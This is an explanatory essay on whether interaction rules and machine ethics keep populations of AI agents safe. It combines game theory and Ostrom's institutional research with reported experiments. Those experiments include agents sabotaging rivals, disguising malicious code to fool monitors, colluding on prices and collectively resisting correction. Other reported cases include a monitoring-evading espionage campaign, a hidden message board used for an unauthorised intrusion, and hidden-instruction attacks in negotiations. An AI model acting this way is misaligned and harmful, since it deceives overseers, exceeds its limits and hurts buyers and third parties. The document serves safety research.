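# Interaction protocols and machine ethics for stable coexistence among many AI agents

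## Many AI agents in one environment, and the claim about rules and ethics

Researchers in AI safety have mostly studied one system at a time and asked whether it does what its maker and user want. Companies now run many AI systems that interact by placing orders, quoting prices, handing over tasks and editing the same code. Whether the whole collection stays safe is a separate question. One answer is that good rules of interaction, together with ethical dispositions in the systems themselves, will keep it safe. This idea has roots in economics, political science and older computer science research on multi-agent systems.

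Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI system to order tinned tomatoes. A cannery uses another system to set its prices, and a haulage firm uses a third to assign lorries. A rival supermarket has its own purchasing system, which buys from the same cannery and needs the same lorries. Each system is an agent, meaning it chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and the four principals want different things. The four agents form a population because they share an environment and affect one another, regardless of who made them.

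They also depend on one another. The pricing agent treats orders as evidence of demand, the purchasing agents treat prices as evidence of scarcity, and the logistics agent plans from both. If one purchasing agent doubles an order as a precaution, the pricing agent raises the price, the rival's agent orders early to avoid paying more later, and the logistics agent reserves lorries for tomatoes that nobody needs, even though no agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed its principal.

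A firm that owned all four agents could rewrite them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the public internet with no central authority. With each step, more of the controls lie outside the firm that deployed the agent, and failures can arise between agents where no single firm's controls apply. The tomato trade has agreed rules if the firms deal through a marketplace with its own terms, and perhaps none if their agents find one another online.

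### The dilemma in numbers

Game theory has a simple model of the conflicting interests in such a case. Suppose lorries are scarce, and each supermarket's agent can either book the space it needs (cooperate) or book double to be safe (defect). In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the payoff to the first agent's principal and the second is the payoff to the second agent's principal.

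| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives the first agent more either way. The second agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Its welfare, the sum of all parties' payoffs, is 2, compared with 6 if both cooperate. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-party version described here.

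Who counts as a party matters when adding up the effects of cooperation. Two canneries that agree to keep prices high are cooperating at shoppers' expense, and a total that covers only the canneries would leave out the harm to shoppers.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, including one similar to the lorry example. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with up to 30 automatic requests a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Communication did not always help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

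A penalty can make cooperation the better choice. If the haulier charges an amount *s* for double booking, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − *s*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating once *s* exceeds 2. Against a defector, any charge above 1 is enough. If the haulier catches only one double booking in four, the charge has to exceed 8 to have the same effect on average.

Changing what an agent cares about can also make it cooperate. Suppose an agent adds *w* times the other party's payoff to its own. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above two thirds. An agent that gives weight to others' payoffs as well as its own is called prosocial. Defectors can exploit such an agent. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so an agent with *w* above a quarter cooperates even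 though its principal gets nothing.

### Protocol, institution and ethics

The haulier's penalty requires a booking system, a definition of double booking, and somebody who checks for it and collects the penalty. Calling all of these "rules" makes it easy to miss the differences between them.

The booking system is an interaction protocol, a specification of the messages and moves open to each party, their order, and what they commit the party to. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a widely supported example that Google launched in April 2025. As Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains, an agent publishes a structured card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks. Since March 2026 the standard has included signed cards, which let a reader verify the agent's identity but don't ensure that the agent is honest.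 The cannery's agent can still send a valid A2A message promising a delivery date it will not keep.

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and means of enforcement that governs a population's interactions. Some systems look like institutions but lack enforcement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a protocol that gives agents on blockchains portable identities and records feedback about them, so that strangers can judge whom to deal with. The protocol did not tie reviews to actual transactions. Across the three networks studied, the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation ranged from about 0.3 to 5.5 US cents, and between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being false identities under common control.

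Cognizant, a software-services company, demonstrated a much stricter arrangement in *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026). A buyer sets a mandate, a hotel's agent submits a sealed bid, and ordinary deterministic code decides whether a deal is possible. The buyer approves the deal before any money moves. The buyer's agent cannot commit the buyer beyond the mandate, however persuasive the hotel's agent is. This is called regimentation, which means making a forbidden action impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. It suits a price limit because a price limit is a number. A vendor's demonstration with an invented hotel gives little evidence of how regimentation would work for terms that are harder to write down.

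An agent's ethics concern what it will not do even when it could. Machine ethics is the study and design of moral considerations that an artificial agent itself applies when making choices. Another Anthropic experiment shows how much these considerations can matter. Three copies of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that killed rival processes, and passed off malicious code as another agent's work.

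Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, a newer model, ended in a truce. The set-up was the same for all, so the difference must come from the models. Not all of it can be credited to ethics, though, because Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

### The claim as five premises

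Stated in full, the claim about rules and ethics has five premises.

1. There will be many AI systems with different makers, principals and goals, and they will depend on one another.
2. Aligning each system with its principal does not settle what happens between the systems.
3. Rules can make harmless conduct an agent's best choice wherever they can describe and enforce it.
4. Where the rules are silent, the agents' own ethics restrain them.
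5. Rules and ethics both last as the agents change and multiply.

The conclusion that the population stays safe and stable follows only if rules and ethics together leave no serious gap, which is a demanding condition. A conscientious agent adds little where a rule is already enforced effectively. The problem is an unscrupulous agent that finds a case the rules do not cover.

Different people have argued for different parts of the argument. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, an essay for machine-learning researchers, Akbir defends the first two premises. Akbir argues that companies improve their systems by deploying them and collecting data, and that customers adopt new products slowly, so progress takes months or years and rivals have time to keep up. The result is many systems of similar ability that act and learn in the same world. This reasoning depends heavily on deployment data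 being the bottleneck. If a developer could improve its systems quickly without such data, it might leave the others behind, and premise 1 would fail.

A large population of agents may also be less varied than one would expect from its size. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game, all running on the same model, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents with different owners and histories would presumably differ more, but a population that runs on a few models could still make the same mistake everywhere at once.

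The cleanest evidence for premise 2 is a pricing game, also from Anthropic. Three to eight agents, each acting for a seller, had the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Every agent served its own principal well, but buyers would bear the loss.

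*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) made an early case for the means named in premise 3. It proposed a research field on how human and artificial agents can improve their joint welfare, and included commitments and institutions among the capabilities to study. It also warned that agents can use skill at cooperating to exclude or coerce others. Much of the evidence from human institutions comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources. The economist Robin Hanson has put more trust in shared law than in shared values to protect humans among powerful machines. More recently, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argued that safety is partly a property of the institutions that agents inhabit, since aligning agents one by one does not guarantee that the population is aligned.

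Premise 3 depends heavily on its qualification, "wherever they can describe and enforce it". Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School studied more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over matters such as employment contracts and leases. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, one of the most effective agents got its opponent to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages. Negotiation rules have to let the parties send messages, and it is hard to specify in advance every message that amounts to an attack.

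Developers have begun to work on premise 4. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a *Financial Times* report of October 2026, describes Anthropic consulting law firms about "negotiating norms", or how an agent can press its client's case and still respect a fair outcome. In an experiment that Anthropic published in September, agents swapped books on behalf of 201 employees in six offices. Half had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to also see that everyone left with a book. By Clubic's account, the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless ones scored only 0.02 points higher, compared with a gain of 0.12 from using a stronger model. Restraint was still a slight disadvantage in that setting, and it came from an instruction that a principal could leave out.

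Premise 5 is the least tested. Lee and colleagues point out that a turn-taking protocol that works for a few agents may break down among many, once some learn to flood the channel to get ahead. An owner can also copy or repurpose an agent at will, so its past good conduct is weaker evidence of how it will behave than a person's would be.

### How far agents already deal with one another

Premise 1 is a forecast that was partly true in 2026, and the infrastructure is spreading fast. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April, up from just over 50 a year earlier, with production use in supply chains, finance and insurance. By August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, Huawei was using the protocol to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, and Tencent's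 WeChat was connecting to such assistants. Both foundations promote the standard, and the number of supporters doesn't measure how many transactions use it.

Figures for actual trade between agents are scarce. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which includes purchasing data from 2023, reported that Walmart International had automated negotiations over more than $7 billion of spending. However, it did this with purchasing tools such as chatbots and electronic auctions, and the figure does not show that suppliers had agents too. State of AI Report's *Agentic commerce* cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents influenced about 20% of online holiday sales in 2025. Influencing a human shopper falls far short of one agent buying from another, and according to the same page, retailers had not yet released their first hard figures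 on purchases that agents complete.

In a Visa survey from January and February 2026, summarised in The Paypers' *Visa research maps consumer and business readiness for agentic commerce*, 53% of business decision-makers said they would let their agents negotiate prices or terms directly with other agents. But PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) reported that fixed terms, with payment due after thirty days, were still dominant between companies in September. Using agents to negotiate payment dates and discounts was still a prospect.

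The best-documented deals come from *Project Deal* (2026), a small Anthropic experiment in which agents represented 69 employees in a week-long market for the employees' belongings. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with no set negotiation protocol and no human approval, and the owners then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, some employees had a weaker model without knowing it. The stronger model sold the same items for $3.64 more on average, against a median price of $12, but people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. An institution that relies on injured parties to complain could therefore miss this kind of disadvantage.

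The largest open gathering of agents is probably Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Superminds Test* (2026) reports that it has more than two million agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) analyses records from January to March 2026, which contain about 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments from 174,458 distinct agents, so the active population seems to have been far smaller than the reported total. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes the exchanges as unscripted, among varied agents with independent operators. Lee and colleagues are more cautious, because public posts do not reveal how much an owner's prompting influenced them. By their definition, a society of agents must have individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and scale, and they know of no population that yet has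 all four.

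## What safe and stable mean for a population of agents

The conclusion of the argument about rules and ethics is that a population of agents will stay safe and stable. "Stable" has at least four meanings, and a population can be stable in one sense but not another. Safety is a separate property, because an arrangement that no agent has reason to leave may still do considerable harm to people outside it.

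### Four senses of stability

The first sense is equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs, as with double booking in the lorry example. The agents could still gain by switching together. Equilibrium also doesn't establish how they would respond to a disturbance.

Evolutionary stability, an idea from biology, concerns what happens when successful strategies multiply. Owners of AI agents might drop the ones that earn little and copy the ones that earn a lot. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy cannot spread through a population that uses it. Write E(A, B) for what an agent earns by playing A against an agent playing B. Strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T, either

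- E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or
- E(S, S) equals E(T, S), and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T).

While newcomers are rare, they almost always meet residents, so the comparison in the first line usually determines whether they spread. The second line covers newcomers that do exactly as well against residents as residents do against each other. An equilibrium does not keep such newcomers out, and their numbers can then grow by chance.

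A third sense is that small shocks die out. Suppose two supermarkets' purchasing agents each respond to a rise in the other's orders with a rise *k* times as large, and one of them orders ten extra pallets of tomatoes by mistake. If *k* is 0.5, the extra orders shrink from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and eventually fade. If *k* is 1.2, they grow from 10 to 12 to 14.4 and keep growing until one supermarket's budget runs out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million.

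The fourth sense is recovery from large shocks. Where everyone drives on the left, a driver who strays to the right soon has reason to go back. If most drivers switched at once, the right would become the safer side and traffic would settle there. Recovery therefore depends on how much of the population can change before the rest have reason to follow. Such shocks could happen among AI agents, because a developer that updates a model may change every agent running on it on the same day.

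### Tit-for-tat and constant defection

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a population can be safe or stable in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the supermarkets' agents face the same booking decision repeatedly, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier table, and each round has a 0.9 chance of leading to another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A constant defector books double every time.

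Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in every round and earn 3 × 10 = 30 each. A tit-for-tat agent that meets a constant defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine expected further rounds, for a total of 9. The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Two defectors earn 10 each.

| Expected earnings of | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
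|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

Let *x* be the share of tit-for-tat agents in a large population whose members meet at random. A tit-for-tat agent earns 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) on average, or 9 + 21*x*. A defector earns 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*), or 10 + 4*x*. Tit-for-tat agents earn more than defectors when *x* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%.

Below that share, defection does better, so a population playing either strategy can resist a few newcomers playing the other. If agents gradually switch to whichever strategy earns more, cooperation recovers even after a shock turns nine tenths of the population into defectors. It does not recover if every agent becomes a defector, which a bad update could cause if they all ran on the same model.

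Tit-for-tat agents can spread through a population of defectors from a starting share below 1/17 if they can find one another. A tit-for-tat agent that has a fraction *r* of its meetings with others of its type earns 9 + 21*r*, while the defectors earn about 10. It earns more than they do once *r* exceeds 1/21, however few tit-for-tat agents there are.

All of this depends on a good chance of meeting again. If the chance of another round is *p*, two tit-for-tat agents earn 3/(1 − *p*) each, and a constant defector earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) against one of them. The defector earns more when *p* is below one half. At 0.4, for example, a defector earns about 5.7 against a tit-for-tat agent, while a second tit-for-tat agent would earn only 5. Against a defector, another defector earns about 1.7 and a tit-for-tat agent about 0.7, so defecting is the better strategy however many of the agents play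 tit-for-tat.

An agent could also alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on against tit-for-tat. This beats steady cooperation whenever *p* is below two thirds. At *p* = 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, constant defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8. Tit-for-tat would then resist constant defectors but would not be an equilibrium, because an equilibrium has to withstand every deviation.

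The relevant *p* is the chance that the same parties will meet again and recognise each other. If an owner can relaunch a defecting agent under a new name, *p* may be low even in a market that will last for decades. Most reviewers on ERC-8004 seemed to be false identities, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

Tit-for-tat also copes badly with small errors. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat agents books double because of a garbled message. Its partner retaliates in the next round, just as the first agent goes back to cooperating. The first agent then retaliates in turn, and the two keep alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 each per round instead of 3. If each agent lets a defection pass one time in four, the cycle ends after three retaliations on average. Over ten rounds, a constant defector would earn an average of 23 against such a forgiving agent, compared with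 14 against strict tit-for-tat, but this is still less than the 30 it would earn by cooperating.

Too much forgiveness causes a different problem, because it lets defectors profit. An agent that cooperates unconditionally earns 30 with tit-for-tat agents and 30 with its own kind, as a tit-for-tat agent does. Tit-for-tat therefore fails both conditions for evolutionary stability, and unconditional cooperators can accumulate. A constant defector earns 5 × 10 = 50 from each of them. If their share is *c* and everyone else plays tit-for-tat, the first defector to arrive earns 14 + 36*c* on average, which exceeds 30 once *c* is above 4/9, or about 44%.

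Defectors then spread, and the unconditional cooperators lose most because they earn nothing from defectors. Cooperation survives if enough tit-for-tat agents are left when the unconditional cooperators have died out. A prosocial agent that puts a weight above two thirds on its partner's payoff behaves just like an unconditional cooperator in this game, which is one way competition could select against ethical agents.

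### Safety as a separate property

A population is safe if what its agents do together causes no serious harm to anyone, whether a principal or an outsider. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system can behave badly even when each component behaves well, and the reverse. An assessment has to consider system-wide effects in light of the system's purpose. Stability determines how long a state of affairs lasts, not whether it is good or bad.

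A price cartel shows the difference between stable and safe. Two canneries face the same payoffs as before, and cooperating now means keeping the price high. Each earns 3 a round while both do so. If one undercuts the other, it earns 5 once, and then a price war leaves both earning 1 a round. With a 0.9 chance of another round, keeping the price high is worth 30 in expectation and undercutting for good is worth 14. The cartel is stable for the same reasons that honest lorry booking was, and its agents may be serving their principals faithfully. But shoppers pay for the extra 4 a round that the canneries earn between them, and the higher price makes some go without tomatoes.

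Something like this may already have happened with fairly simple software. Hammond and colleagues describe research on German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with some competition. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from margins rather than a record of an agreement. But we would expect collusion to raise margins more where a station had only one rival to match, and Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest collusion.

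The cannery that undercuts its partner breaks up a stable order, and shoppers benefit. Regulators who want safe markets therefore sometimes want less stability. For example, Hammond and colleagues mention that permitting only more widely spaced prices can obstruct collusion among pricing algorithms. Anyone who claims that rules and ethics will keep a population of agents stable has to say which order they will stabilise and for whose benefit.

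### How aligned agents can fail together

Premise 2 is that aligning each system with its principal does not determine how the systems interact. Hammond and colleagues sort the possible failures by how closely the agents' objectives agree and by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but cannot fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome in which one agent could do better without another doing worse. Mutual double booking counts as conflict under this broad definition, even though neither agent attacks the other. Collusion is cooperation that is undesirable, usually because it harms an outsider.

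The researchers produced miscoordination in a small driving experiment. They trained one language model on American conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both drivers used GPT-3.5, which is very old by 2026 standards, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. The cause of the failures is more general, because each driver followed a good rule that was incompatible with the other's.

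Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, but not conflict or collusion, to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. In conflict and collusion, the agents' own objectives work against a good outcome, and greater ability could make things worse.

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 only partly support the optimistic view. In one test, 10 to 80 agents worked on a single game program for 12 hours. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted, and the games were poor in every case.

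Another test comes close to isolating the group as the source of failure. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 episodes per model, the majority chose correctly about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups running on the other models. The agents shared a goal and were individually competent, but when groups chose wrongly, their members had either failed to mention what they alone knew or given way to an apparent consensus.

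Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure and often occur together:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another does not, and may have reason to hide it.
- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or the choices of those who deploy agents, favours undesirable behaviour.
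- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops, as the textbook sellers did.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit both sides.
- **Emergent agency:** harmless systems in combination acquire goals or abilities that none has alone.
- **Multi-agent security:** a group offers attackers openings that a single system does not.

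### Incompatible instructions on one project

Anthropic's experiment with the three agents rewriting one Python program tests conflict directly. Each agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on its own virtual machine, and all three could reach a fourth machine that held the program. Each episode lasted four hours. Anthropic counted an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one stopped taking part, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. The remaining episodes ended without a resolution.

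Every model escalated at first. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised a script for killing rival processes as a system health monitor. The models differed more in whether they could stop. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved, while Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

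Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of the 120 episodes, in some only after a lockout that the agents then reversed. The interactions were unstable in the sense that small interferences grew instead of dying out, but newer models recovered better afterwards.

One could object that this experiment barely supports premise 2. A software firm that asks for a rewrite in Rust doesn't want its agent to write malware against colleagues, so the agents that did this were also badly aligned with their own principals. On this view, the Mythos 5 result suggests that better alignment of single agents, or just better judgement, removes most of the problem. The truces were also between copies of one model, which may be unusually good at interpreting one another's messages and actions. Anthropic did not report this test with a mixture of models.

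The objection is fair about the malware, but it does not address the terms on which the agents made peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep the version that performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. When it won, the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions. The result was peaceful, and perhaps sensible, but no principal had agreed to the contest.

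The three instructions could not all be carried out, and an agent's loyalty to its own principal cannot determine which should give way. A person with authority over the project could decide, or a rule about who owns the code could. This conflict seems a better reason to accept premise 2 than the sabotage is. Collusion like that in Anthropic's pricing game is another reason.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

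Anderson (2026) argues more generally, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. Anderson cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can collectively resist human correction even when each accepts it individually.

He also discusses a hacking group that used Claude for an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the subtasks' combined purpose. Because the case involved a single, malicious principal, it bears more on how to monitor a group of agents than on conflicts between principals.

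Agents can also develop their own conventions. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents under test set up a hidden message board and took their peers' conduct as a reason to join in, although doing so served no one's assigned purpose. Such a convention could be very stable, because each agent that follows it gives the others more reason to follow it too.

Fixing one kind of failure can cause another. Anthropic tested how well an agent detects lies by giving it reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. More suspicion would help an agent in this test but hurt it in the four-agent decision test, where the group had to believe a single member against an apparent consensus.

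Anderson sees a similar difficulty in training. Agents that learn to work for a group may defer to it too readily and end up colluding, while agents that learn by competing may become exploitative. He reports that Claude models trained to resist hostile agents lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training combined with some business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8, though this presumably also reduced the model's resistance to hostile agents.

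## What the study of human institutions found

Premise 3 is that rules can make harmless conduct an agent's best choice, and much of the evidence for it comes from studies of people. Fishers, herders and farmers have kept shared resources productive for generations, in some cases for centuries, under rules they made and enforced themselves. Elinor Ostrom identified what the lasting arrangements had in common and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this research.

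### A resource that each user gains by overusing

Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* describes a common-pool resource as one where each person's use leaves less for others and where it is hard to keep people out. Fisheries, forests and groundwater are the usual examples. The overloaded job system in Anthropic's experiment was similar, because every request took up capacity and nothing stopped an agent from sending more.

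*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reported laboratory experiments in which eight people each divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more in. If a private token earns 5 and a shared token earns 23 − *X*/4, where *X* is the total number of tokens in the shared investment, the group gains *X*(18 − *X*/4) over keeping everything private. This gain peaks at 324 when *X* is 36.

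If the group starts at that point, with an average of 4.5 shared tokens per person, a person who adds one more gains about 7.6 and reduces the other seven's combined gain by about 7.9. Everyone has the same reason to add more. At the Nash equilibrium, each person puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group's gain falls to 128, about 40% of the maximum.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument famous in 1968 with the example of a pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so the herders overgraze the pasture. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the policy conclusion was that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent ruin.

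Ostrom replied that Hardin had modelled a pasture open to anyone, whereas most real pastures belonged to communities that limited their use. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), adds that the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma are helpless because investigators keep them apart. Herders, by contrast, can talk to one another and change the rules. Some groups manage this and others fail, so she treated whether a group would succeed as a question for fieldwork.

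The fieldwork gave little support to the idea that governments generally manage shared resources better. Researchers found no statistical difference in tree density between 76 forests that governments had legally protected and 87 others. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers outperformed government systems, and still did when the database grew to 229 systems.

### Eight features of lasting institutions

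Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities shared. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, but the rules associated with success varied from place to place. She had to give up the search, and in 1990 she published eight broader "design principles" instead.

The Nepalese canals illustrate the problems the principles solve. A farmer near the head of a canal can take water before it reaches anyone downstream, and each farmer would rather leave cleaning and repairs to others.

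1. Boundaries are clear. Farmers know who may draw water and which channels belong to the system, so those who maintain the canal can expect to benefit from their work.
2. Rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more. A schedule has to suit the seasons and the terrain, and farmers will resent repairing a canal that mainly waters somebody else's land.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them. The Nepalese farmers hold annual meetings, where those at the dry end of the canal can report that a rule no longer works.
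4. The users do the monitoring, or the monitors answer to them. A farmer who can see that others are taking only their share has less reason to fear being the only one who does.
5. Sanctions start low and rise with repeated offences. A farmer who misreads the schedule stays on good terms with the group, while a persistent thief pays more each time.
6. Users can resolve conflicts quickly and cheaply nearby. Two farmers who disagree about whose turn it was can get a decision before they start retaliating.
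7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules. Otherwise a farmer who lost at the meeting could ask an official to overturn the decision.
8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation. A small group can manage each branch of the canal while a wider body divides the water between branches.

Game theorists had suggested that users could deter cheating with a "grim trigger", under which a single breach ends cooperation for good. Ostrom's team found no community that did this. Graduated sanctions avoid the long run of retaliation that one garbled message set off between two tit-for-tat agents.

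### Levels of rules, and norms that nobody wrote

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as when a farmer may open a sluice. Collective-choice rules determine how the group makes and changes operational rules, perhaps by a majority vote at the annual meeting. Constitutional rules determine who takes part in those decisions and how the decision procedure can change.

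The cryptocurrency Ethereum shows what can happen when the constitutional level is missing. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) describes how a hacker diverted millions of dollars from an Ethereum project called The DAO in 2016. The code had no procedure for deciding what to do. After weeks of debate, the Ethereum Foundation held a kind of vote among coin holders, largely outside the software, and the outcome was to rewrite the ledger to undo the theft. Some users objected that the code should be the final authority even when it was flawed. A market of AI agents could face the same dispute if one of them found a profitable loophole in the protocol.

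The economist Douglass North distinguished formal rules, such as laws and contracts, from informal norms and conventions. The two can conflict. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes how the Nepalese municipality of Dhulikhel banned villagers from taking anything out of a forest where they had customarily collected leaf litter for their animals' bedding and fallen twigs for firewood. Compliance was very poor, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

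*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) interprets the hidden message board at OpenAI as a case of informal conventions overtaking a formal rule. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems.

### A grammar for rules

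Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, offered a way to write such arrangements down precisely. A full rule has five parts:

- the attribute, which identifies the people or agents it applies to
- the deontic, which is "must", "may" or "must not"
- the aim, which is the action or outcome concerned
- the condition, which covers when, where and how the statement applies
- the "or else", which is the sanction for a breach

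A shared strategy has only an attribute, an aim and a condition. A norm adds the deontic, and a rule also has an "or else". Here is one way to limit lorry bookings, written in all three forms:

| Type | Statement |
|---|---|
| Shared strategy | When lorries are scarce, purchasing agents book only the space their confirmed orders need. |
| Norm | When lorries are scarce, purchasing agents must book only the space their confirmed orders need. |
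| Rule | When lorries are scarce, purchasing agents must book only the space their confirmed orders need, or else the haulier charges them for the excess and suspends them after a third breach. |

Agents follow the shared strategy because each finds it sensible, so an agent that changes its mind can stop without breaking an obligation. The rule depends on other rules that give somebody the duty to check bookings and collect the charge. Computer scientists often use "norm" more broadly than Crawford and Ostrom do. They apply it to any statement of what an agent must, may or must not do that the agent can break, whether or not a sanction follows.

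A norm with no sanction can still affect behaviour if an agent places a negative value on breaking it. Ostrom treated norms as values that people attach to actions such as lying, weighted by how strongly they hold them. Let *d* be the amount that the agent's own norm subtracts from its payoff for double booking, *s* the haulier's charge, and *q* the chance that the haulier catches the agent. Double booking against a cooperator gains the agent 2 before these deductions, so it cooperates when *d* + *qs* is above 2.

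If the haulier still catches one double booking in four, a charge above 4 is enough to deter an agent with *d* = 1, half of what it takes to deter an agent with no scruples. This is the simplest argument for combining rules with ethics, because even a modest disposition makes an imperfect rule more effective. However, it assumes that introducing a charge leaves *d* unchanged, which experiments on people give some reason to doubt.

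### How the principles fared across many cases

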